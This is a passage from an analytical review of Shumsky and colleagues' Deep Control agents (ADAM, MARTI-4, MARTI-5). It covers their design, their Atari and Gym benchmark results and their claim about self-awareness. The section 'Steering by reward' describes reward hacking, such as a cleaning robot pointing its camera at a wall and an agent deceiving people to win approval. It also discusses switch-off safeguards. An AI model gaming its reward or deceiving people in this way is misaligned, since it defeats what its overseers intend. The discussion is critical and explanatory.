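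MARTI-4 also changes where the agent stores its reward estimates. In the lecture, the striatum makes these estimates using the signal from the cortical area proposing an action and diffuse input from other cortical areas, which provides context. In MARTI-4, the reward tables are inside the cortical columns and the striatum only counts. No part of the system can learn that "up" is right for one combination of horizontal and vertical position and wrong for another, unless a single column happens to receive both coordinates. The highest-reward rule may therefore have failed because of this arrangement, so its failure is weak evidence about how the brain chooses actions.

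*Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop* describes Naoya Arakawa's program, which keeps the reward learner separate from the cortex. The learner receives the observation and the cortex's proposed action, and gives or withholds the "Go" signal. The cortex is a small neural network whose proposals are mostly random at first. It learns to predict the actions that got a "Go", so its proposals improve. Like MARTI-4, the program omits the thalamic loop, and the "Go" signal passes straight to the cortex.

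Arakawa argues for this division partly on anatomical grounds. The output nucleus of the basal ganglia has around 100,000 neurons, while the cortex has around 100 million minicolumns, so the basal ganglia may be too coarse to pick out individual actions. They could still control when an action starts. MARTI-4 has no such control of timing, because its striatum has to return some action at every step.

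Arakawa tested the program on a very small task with four cues and two actions, where the right action earned a reward one step later. The program learned the task, but this is little evidence about which division of labour is better, since Pong is much harder and nobody has run the two programs on the same problem. In both programs, as in ADAM, a cortex that learns from the actions already carried out can become fixed on a poor habit. Arakawa suggests remedying this with random proposals or by using reward in the cortex.

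### Chunks, options and feudal networks

In reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced "options" in 1999 as a way to act in units longer than a single step. An option is a small policy with a condition for starting and a condition for stopping, such as "follow the corridor until you reach a door". It selects each action according to the current situation. A chunk in Deep Control, by contrast, is a recorded sequence, and the planner has to switch to another chunk when something unexpected happens. An upper-layer symbol, which offers several chunks to choose from, is closer to an option. The agent finds these symbols by counting and clustering, which is an advantage because Sutton, Precup and Singh left open where good options come from. Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup later showed how an agent can learn options directly from reward.

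In the feudal networks that Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues published in 2017, a "manager" network sets goals and a "worker" network receives a reward for moving towards them. In Deep Control, the upper layer narrows the choice to a list of candidates, and the lower layer picks from the list using values it has learned itself. The lower layer gets no reward for following the upper layer, which avoids the need to design a second reward, but it can only do what is on the list.

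Pivovarov and Shumsky say the main difference is that such systems define goals and subgoals in the same sensorimotor space, while each level of Deep Control has its own, more abstract space. Their description fits a 2018 system by Ofir Nachum and colleagues, in which a goal is a target observation, but not feudal networks, whose manager sets goals as directions in a space that the network has learned.

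*Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent system that, like Deep Control, combines a symbolic planner with a learned controller. Unlike Deep Control, it takes an explicit goal as input, so a person can give it a new task by entering a new goal. The planner searches a graph of discrete states for the best route to the goal and gives the controller the first waypoint. When a monitor detects something new, the planner updates its model of the world and searches again.

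### Steering by reward

Shumsky regards this as a feature. He thinks the agent can be credited with free will because it carries out only the plans that its own top layer has formed. People direct it by adjusting its rewards, not by giving it orders. For instance, they can raise the reward for a task they want done. The agent's freedom is limited because it forms its plans to maximise a reward that somebody else controls.

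Steering of this kind can also be slow. Suppose a delivery robot values its usual round at 3 and a neglected one at 1, and its owner raises the reward for the neglected round to 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot would have to complete that round seven times before its value passed 3. But if the robot always picks the more valuable round, it will never try the neglected one, whose value will stay at 1. Cutting the reward for the usual round to zero would work, because the robot keeps making that round, but its value would take 11 rounds to fall below 1.

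A harder problem is that an agent may earn its reward in ways its designers didn't intend. In ADAM, the reward is the reading of one sensor, and the value function ranks chunks by their effect on that reading. If a cleaning robot is rewarded whenever its camera detects no dirt, turning the camera to the wall earns the same reward as cleaning. *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop* contains a small, harmless example. Arakawa had to add a penalty of 0.7 for wrong actions because the learner would otherwise have answered "Go" every time. Shumsky's own account of dopamine, in which animals pursue pleasant surprise for its own sake, suggests the same problem.

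The two ADAM papers don't discuss this objection. Shumsky comes closest to answering it in his book *Vospitanie mashin* ("Bringing Up Machines", 2021). The publisher's summary lists the dangers of machine intelligence, including humanity losing control over its own future. Shumsky proposes making artificial minds as close as possible to human ones in their social instincts and humanistic values, and he calls for a new science of machine education to do it.

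His brain scheme suggests where such instincts would go. In the 2015 lecture, the reward signal comes from two older parts of the brain. The hypothalamus handles the body's needs and inborn reflexes, and the amygdala learns to associate other signals with them. An artificial counterpart would need built-in rewards for things like company or approval. Neither ADAM nor MARTI-4 has them, and MARTI-4's surprise bonus is the only reward either program generates internally. Social rewards would also be open to the original objection, because an agent that values approval can get it by deceiving people. Upbringing only partly solves this problem in humans, and it builds on instincts that evolution supplied.

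Another roboticist, interviewed in Realnoe Vremya's *Robot creator from Innopolis*, puts more weight on direct control. The interviewee warns that the goals people set can have unexpected consequences, and wants machines to have mechanisms that let a person switch them off or change what they are doing. Deep Control could include a similar safeguard. Its planner already deletes unsuitable candidate plans before it compares their values, so a programmer could have it delete forbidden ones too, if someone could identify them among the learned symbols. Shumsky and Baskov use this step only to remove plans that events have made obsolete.

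## What has been built and how well it performs

### ADAM's control tasks

Shumsky tested ADAM on two simulated tasks from OpenAI Gym, a library that researchers use to compare learning agents. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole on top of it. The agent earns a point for every step that the pole stays up, and the target is 200 steps. In MountainCar, a car has to climb out of a valley to a flag, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain speed. The agent loses a point for every step, and the target is to reach the flag in under 200 steps.

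In 2022, Shumsky published learning curves for a one-layer ADAM on two tasks, CartPole and MountainCar. Its rewards rose on both, over roughly 10,000 attempts at CartPole and 5,000 at MountainCar. He didn't compare it with other programs or state how many times he repeated the runs. The tasks are easy, since four numbers describe the whole state of CartPole and two describe that of MountainCar. Success shows little more than that ADAM's basic learning loop works. Pivovarov had an earlier version of the design running on MountainCar by February 2019, when Shumsky showed the test in his talk *The Symbolic Mind of Robots*.

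In the abstract of his plenary report, Shumsky says ADAM can learn more and more complex skills as it gains levels, but a one-layer test can't support that claim. He also mentions an automatic stock-trading system that uses ADAM, then under development at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, but gives no results for it.

### Learning language at a gigabyte an hour

By 2023, Shumsky and Baskov were training a version of ADAM with several layers on text. They chose text because people can check what each layer has learned. The first layer should learn words, the second phrases and the third sentences. They report that ADAM learns from about 1 GB of text an hour on a single processor, however many layers it has. At that rate, it would take about 50 days to process 1.2 TB, the size they give for the training set of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

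Extra layers add little computation because each one receives a shorter stream. If chunks averaged five symbols, the second layer would process a fifth as many symbols as the first, and the third a twenty-fifth. Any number of layers would then need less than 1.25 times the computation of the first.

This is a measure of speed, and Shumsky and Baskov give no measure of quality. Language models are usually tested on how much probability they give to each next word in text they haven't encountered. A program that only counted which word follows which could also get through a terabyte quickly, but it would write nonsense. Without a quality score, we can't tell whether ADAM would be comparable to GPT-3 after its 50 days. Shumsky and Baskov also expected ADAM to learn conversation easily because it has a value function at its core, but they describe no conversations. They promised the language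 results in a separate article. The MARTI-5 paper, which Shumsky co-wrote two and a half years later, contains no language results.

### MARTI-4 on Pong

In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and the first to score 21 points wins. The difference in points therefore runs from −21 to 21. Pivovarov and Shumsky ran MARTI-4, which has two layers, on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory. MARTI-4 received the 128 bytes of the game console's memory as input instead of the screen.

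The main test consisted of three trials of 500 training games and 500 test games. Each game lasted until one side had 21 points or 18,000 frames had passed. MARTI-4 averaged −15.8, equivalent to losing about 21 to 5. Random play averages −20.9, a simple program using the Sarsa learning rule with hand-designed features averages −19, and a human averages −3.

The random and Sarsa scores come from *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced Atari games as a standard test for learning agents. A tree search called UCT scored a perfect 21, but it tried moves in a simulation of the game before making them and took about 15 seconds to choose each action.

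Pivovarov and Shumsky also report much better figures from games that they stopped after 500 steps. In these games, the average score difference improved from −15 to −1 within 500 to 700 games, or three to four hours. They preferred this setup because it shows progress that doesn't show in full games, where the computer opponent still wins most rallies in the end. Stopping early also makes the program look better, because an agent that only keeps the ball in play for longer loses fewer points before the game is stopped. They call their results modest and attribute this to the program having only two layers.

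Using the console's memory has no obvious advantage over using the screen. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, a simple learner that used the memory did better on 25 games and worse on 22 than one that used a basic encoding of the screen. Compared with a learner that used a richer screen encoding, it did better on 20 and worse on 29.

### How MARTI-5 finds the part it controls

Pivovarov and Shumsky published MARTI-5 in December 2025. They state that they did the work in their own time and that no organisation funded it. The paper lists Shumsky's affiliation as Symbolic Mind Inc., which appears to have no public website.

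MARTI-5 is based on the idea that an animal's own body is the most predictable and controllable part of what it perceives. In Pong, the agent's actions move its own paddle but have little effect on its opponent's. The program looks for such a difference in the console's memory. Its thalamus module picks the 10% of the memory bytes that change most often, about 13, as candidates. For each candidate, it creates a group of "where" columns that receive only that byte and the agent's latest action. Another group, the "what" columns, receives all 128 bytes. The names refer to two pathways in the visual cortex. The "what" pathway identifies objects, while the "where" pathway locates them and guides movement.

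Each "where" column measures how much the action helps it to predict its byte. Write $w_n$ for the byte's value at step $n$ and $a_{n-1}$ for the action just taken. The gain in bits is

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{P(w_n \mid a_{n-1}, w_{n-1})}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}$$

where PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. Suppose that the column gives the paddle's next position a probability of 0.3 without knowing the action and 0.9 with it. The gain is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. The column averages its gain over several thousand steps. If the average is at least 1 bit, which amounts to doubling the probability, the program accepts the byte as part of the agent's self. Otherwise it deletes the column.

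Later in the paper, Pivovarov and Shumsky give a second formula that doesn't match the first. Its numerator is the joint probability of the action and the new position. With three equally likely actions, that is $\frac{1}{3} \times 0.9 = 0.3$, and the gain is $\log_2(0.3/0.3) = 0$ bits. The second formula in effect subtracts the unpredictability of the agent's own choice. MARTI-5 makes that choice easier to predict by holding each action for three frames, but the average gain in this example would still be only about 0.6 bits, and a paddle under nearly full control would fail the test. One byte did pass in their experiments, so the program probably uses the first formula.

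The first formula works only while the agent varies its actions, because an agent that always moves up learns nothing from knowing that it moved up. The formula also can't distinguish a body from a record of the agent's commands, so a byte that stored the latest joystick position would pass as a body.

### From a desired situation to a move

Once MARTI-5 has found its paddle, it chooses an action in two stages. Each "what" column picks the next situation with the highest expected reward, and the program takes the paddle's position in that situation as the target. Each "where" column then votes for the action that has most often moved the paddle from its current position to the target. If the paddle is at height 40 and the best next situation has it at 44, the "where" columns vote for the action that has most often moved it from 40 to 44. The action with a majority wins. If none gets at least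 three votes, the program picks one at random.

The "what" columns in MARTI-5 still store expected rewards in a table, but as running averages instead of the totals used in MARTI-4, so a transition no longer gets a high value just because it happened often. A reward also updates the 20 transitions before it, each with 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the earliest gets about an eighth of the full weight. The columns still don't account for how likely a situation is, so they can pick one that depends on an unlikely bounce. The paddle then moves to where it was when that bounce last led to a reward.

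After about 5,000 games, only one candidate had survived, so the agent's "self" was a single byte. Pivovarov and Shumsky write that the agent had no access to the emulator's internal variables, but the console's memory consists of such variables. This matters more for MARTI-5 than it did for MARTI-4. The search for one controllable number works because the console already stores the paddle's position as one number. On a screen, moving the paddle changes many pixels, and no single pixel gives its position. Pivovarov and Shumsky plan to add a neural network that would process the screen first.

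### The scores

Pivovarov and Shumsky trained MARTI-5 on 50,000 games each of Pong and Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. They compare it mainly with DQN, a neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used DQN to show that one program could learn several Atari games from the screen alone.

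The MARTI-5 paper leaves out a closer comparison with Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016), who trained DQN-type networks on the same 128 bytes of Atari memory that MARTI-5 uses, in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*. Their larger memory-only network averaged 178 on Breakout in its best stretch of training. When they retested their best networks with new random seeds, scores fell by about 30%. A drop of that size would put this network at about 125.

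| | Input | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | −20.4 | 1.2 |
| Sarsa | screen features | −19 | 5.2 |
| MARTI-4 | memory | −15.8 | not tested |
| MARTI-5 | memory | −11.5 | 50 |
| Human expert | screen | −3 | 31 |
| Network of Sygnowski and Michalewski | memory | not tested | about 125 |
| DQN, 2013 | screen | 20 | 168 |

MARTI-5 is clearly better than the simple learners. A Sarsa-type program that used the console's memory scored 4 on Breakout, less than a tenth of MARTI-5's score. But Sygnowski and Michalewski's network, using the same input as MARTI-5, scored more than twice as high. It took one to three days on a single graphics card, while MARTI-5 took about 100 hours on one processor.

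Pivovarov and Shumsky write that MARTI-5 substantially outperforms average human play on both Pong and Breakout. Their table shows this only for Breakout, since MARTI-5's −11.5 on Pong is well below the human score of −3. The human scores come from an expert whom Mnih and colleagues tested after about two hours of practice on each game, so the Breakout result is better than Pivovarov and Shumsky claim. Their table lists −4 for random play on Breakout, where a player can't score below zero. They may have subtracted a point for each of the five lives a player loses.

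They date DQN's scores of 20 and 168 to 2015, but these come from the 2013 paper. The 2015 version scored 401 on Breakout, according to *Nature DQN*, a set of notes on that later work. MARTI-5's best game of Breakout reached 420, compared with 225 for the 2013 DQN. MARTI-5 averaged only 50, so such games must be rare, but it had many chances at one in 50,000 attempts.

### Which program needed more practice

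Pivovarov and Shumsky attribute the gap to a fundamental difference in how DQN and MARTI-5 learn. They say DQN first trains offline on a fixed store of about 10 million frames, replaying them for a total of roughly a billion steps, and then stops learning. MARTI-5 learns continuously from a single pass through its experience.

Mnih and colleagues report that DQN learned while it played. It played 10 million frames in total and kept only the latest million in memory. At each step, it learned from 32 past moments drawn at random from this memory. Even if it had done so on every frame, that would make 320 million repetitions, all drawn from the 10 million frames it had played. MARTI-5 played about 170 million steps, some 17 times as much as DQN, and scored lower.

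The contrast is partly valid. Mnih and colleagues tested a finished network, whereas MARTI-5 is still learning when Pivovarov and Shumsky take its final average. MARTI-5 also needs no store of old frames. Pivovarov and Shumsky suggest it may need hundreds of thousands or millions of games to reach its best performance, but needing that many would make it even less efficient in its use of experience.

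### Whether finding itself helps the agent

Pivovarov and Shumsky credit MARTI-5's improvement over MARTI-4 to its ability to separate itself from the world. They didn't run MARTI-5 without this ability, so how much it helped is unknown. The two programs differ in many other ways. MARTI-5 uses running averages, receives a small penalty for every step, passes the whole memory to its columns and was trained on 100 times as many games. Any of these differences could account for the 4.3 points it gained on Pong, though more training alone seems the least likely because MARTI-4 had stopped improving after 500 games.

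Earlier work tests the idea better. In 2012, Marc Bellemare, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling gave a Sarsa program a learned representation of the parts of the screen that the agent controls. In the figures that Mnih and colleagues reproduce, this raised the score from −19 to −17 on Pong and from 5.2 to 6 on Breakout. These gains were small, but those on some other games were larger. On Beam Rider, for example, the score rose from 996 to 1,743.

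*Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) builds the same idea into a neural network, with a separate module for locating what the agent controls. The agent uses this location to explore, and it set a record on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards. Knowing what it controls may therefore help an agent most when it has to explore a large space, which Pong and Breakout hardly test.

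### The claim about self-awareness

Pivovarov and Shumsky conclude from these experiments that a system must be able to distinguish itself from the world to be self-aware, though this ability alone is not enough. They call this "Self-Awareness Principle 1" and suggest that the brain's two visual pathways may have evolved mainly to draw this distinction. They don't claim that MARTI-5 is conscious.

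The MARTI-5 paper responds to the possible objection that the system merely locates a paddle. It argues that in a world as simple as an Atari game, nothing else in the input could count as the self, so locating the paddle is the same as representing the self. It also argues that the same method would produce a richer self-model in a robot with touch, balance and pain. Nobody has built such a system, and it isn't obvious that the method would scale, because a robot's body involves many signals that change together and MARTI-5 tests one number at a time.

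Pivovarov and Shumsky accept that neural networks could develop a self-model without anyone designing it, but they see three differences. MARTI-5's self-model is explicit and a person can inspect it, while a network's would be implicit in its activity. Most language models are trained on data that contains no body they control, so they can't learn the boundary between self and world from it. And ordinary networks have no dedicated machinery for using that boundary. The first and third points apply to DQN but not to the 2018 network, whose module for locating the agent was designed just as deliberately.

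The scores can't establish the principle, because it concerns what self-awareness requires, and a better score would show only that a self-model is useful for playing games. The scores are also weak evidence of that usefulness, since DQN plays both games far better without an explicit self-model.

### A hierarchy that the tests didn't use

Deep Control is supposed to plan far ahead by stacking many layers, but none of these behavioural tests used a deep stack. ADAM had one layer in CartPole and MountainCar. MARTI-4 had two, but the second didn't cluster chunks by their contexts, which the upper layers of Deep Control are meant to do. After MARTI-4, Pivovarov and Shumsky wrote that the design would show its full power only with many more layers. Three years later, they limited MARTI-5 to two layers without hierarchical planning to study the self-model separately.

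All of these results come from Shumsky and his co-authors. The AGI conference sent each submission to two or three reviewers and accepted 36 of 72, including the ADAM paper, but such reviewers don't normally rerun the program. Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of mathematical papers, lists four papers that cite the 2022 account of ADAM. No independent group appears to have replicated either program.

Neural networks have made the original argument for building Deep Control outdated. Shumsky argued in 2022, and again with Baskov in 2023, that a deep network chooses only the next step, so it can look further ahead only through a search that takes a lot of computing. In his 2019 talk, he had estimated that AlphaZero's search took more than a hundred times as much computing as training its network. But search was never the only option, since DQN picks each action in a single pass through its network,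 using estimates that already include later rewards.

DQN struggled when rewards were very far apart, as in Montezuma's Revenge. But by 2020, a neural-network agent called Agent57 had succeeded on 57 Atari games, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games. Shumsky published the argument two years later, in the first ADAM paper. Agent57 used a controller that adjusted how it learned in each game, and no tree search, though it needed far more practice than DQN.

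Agents built on language models have since moved even further from his description. They write a plan in words, divide it into steps, carry out the steps with software tools and revise the plan when a step fails. They learned to do this partly from text in which people describe their plans, so they don't show whether a machine could build such a hierarchy of plans and steps from its own sensor readings alone, as Deep Control is meant to do.
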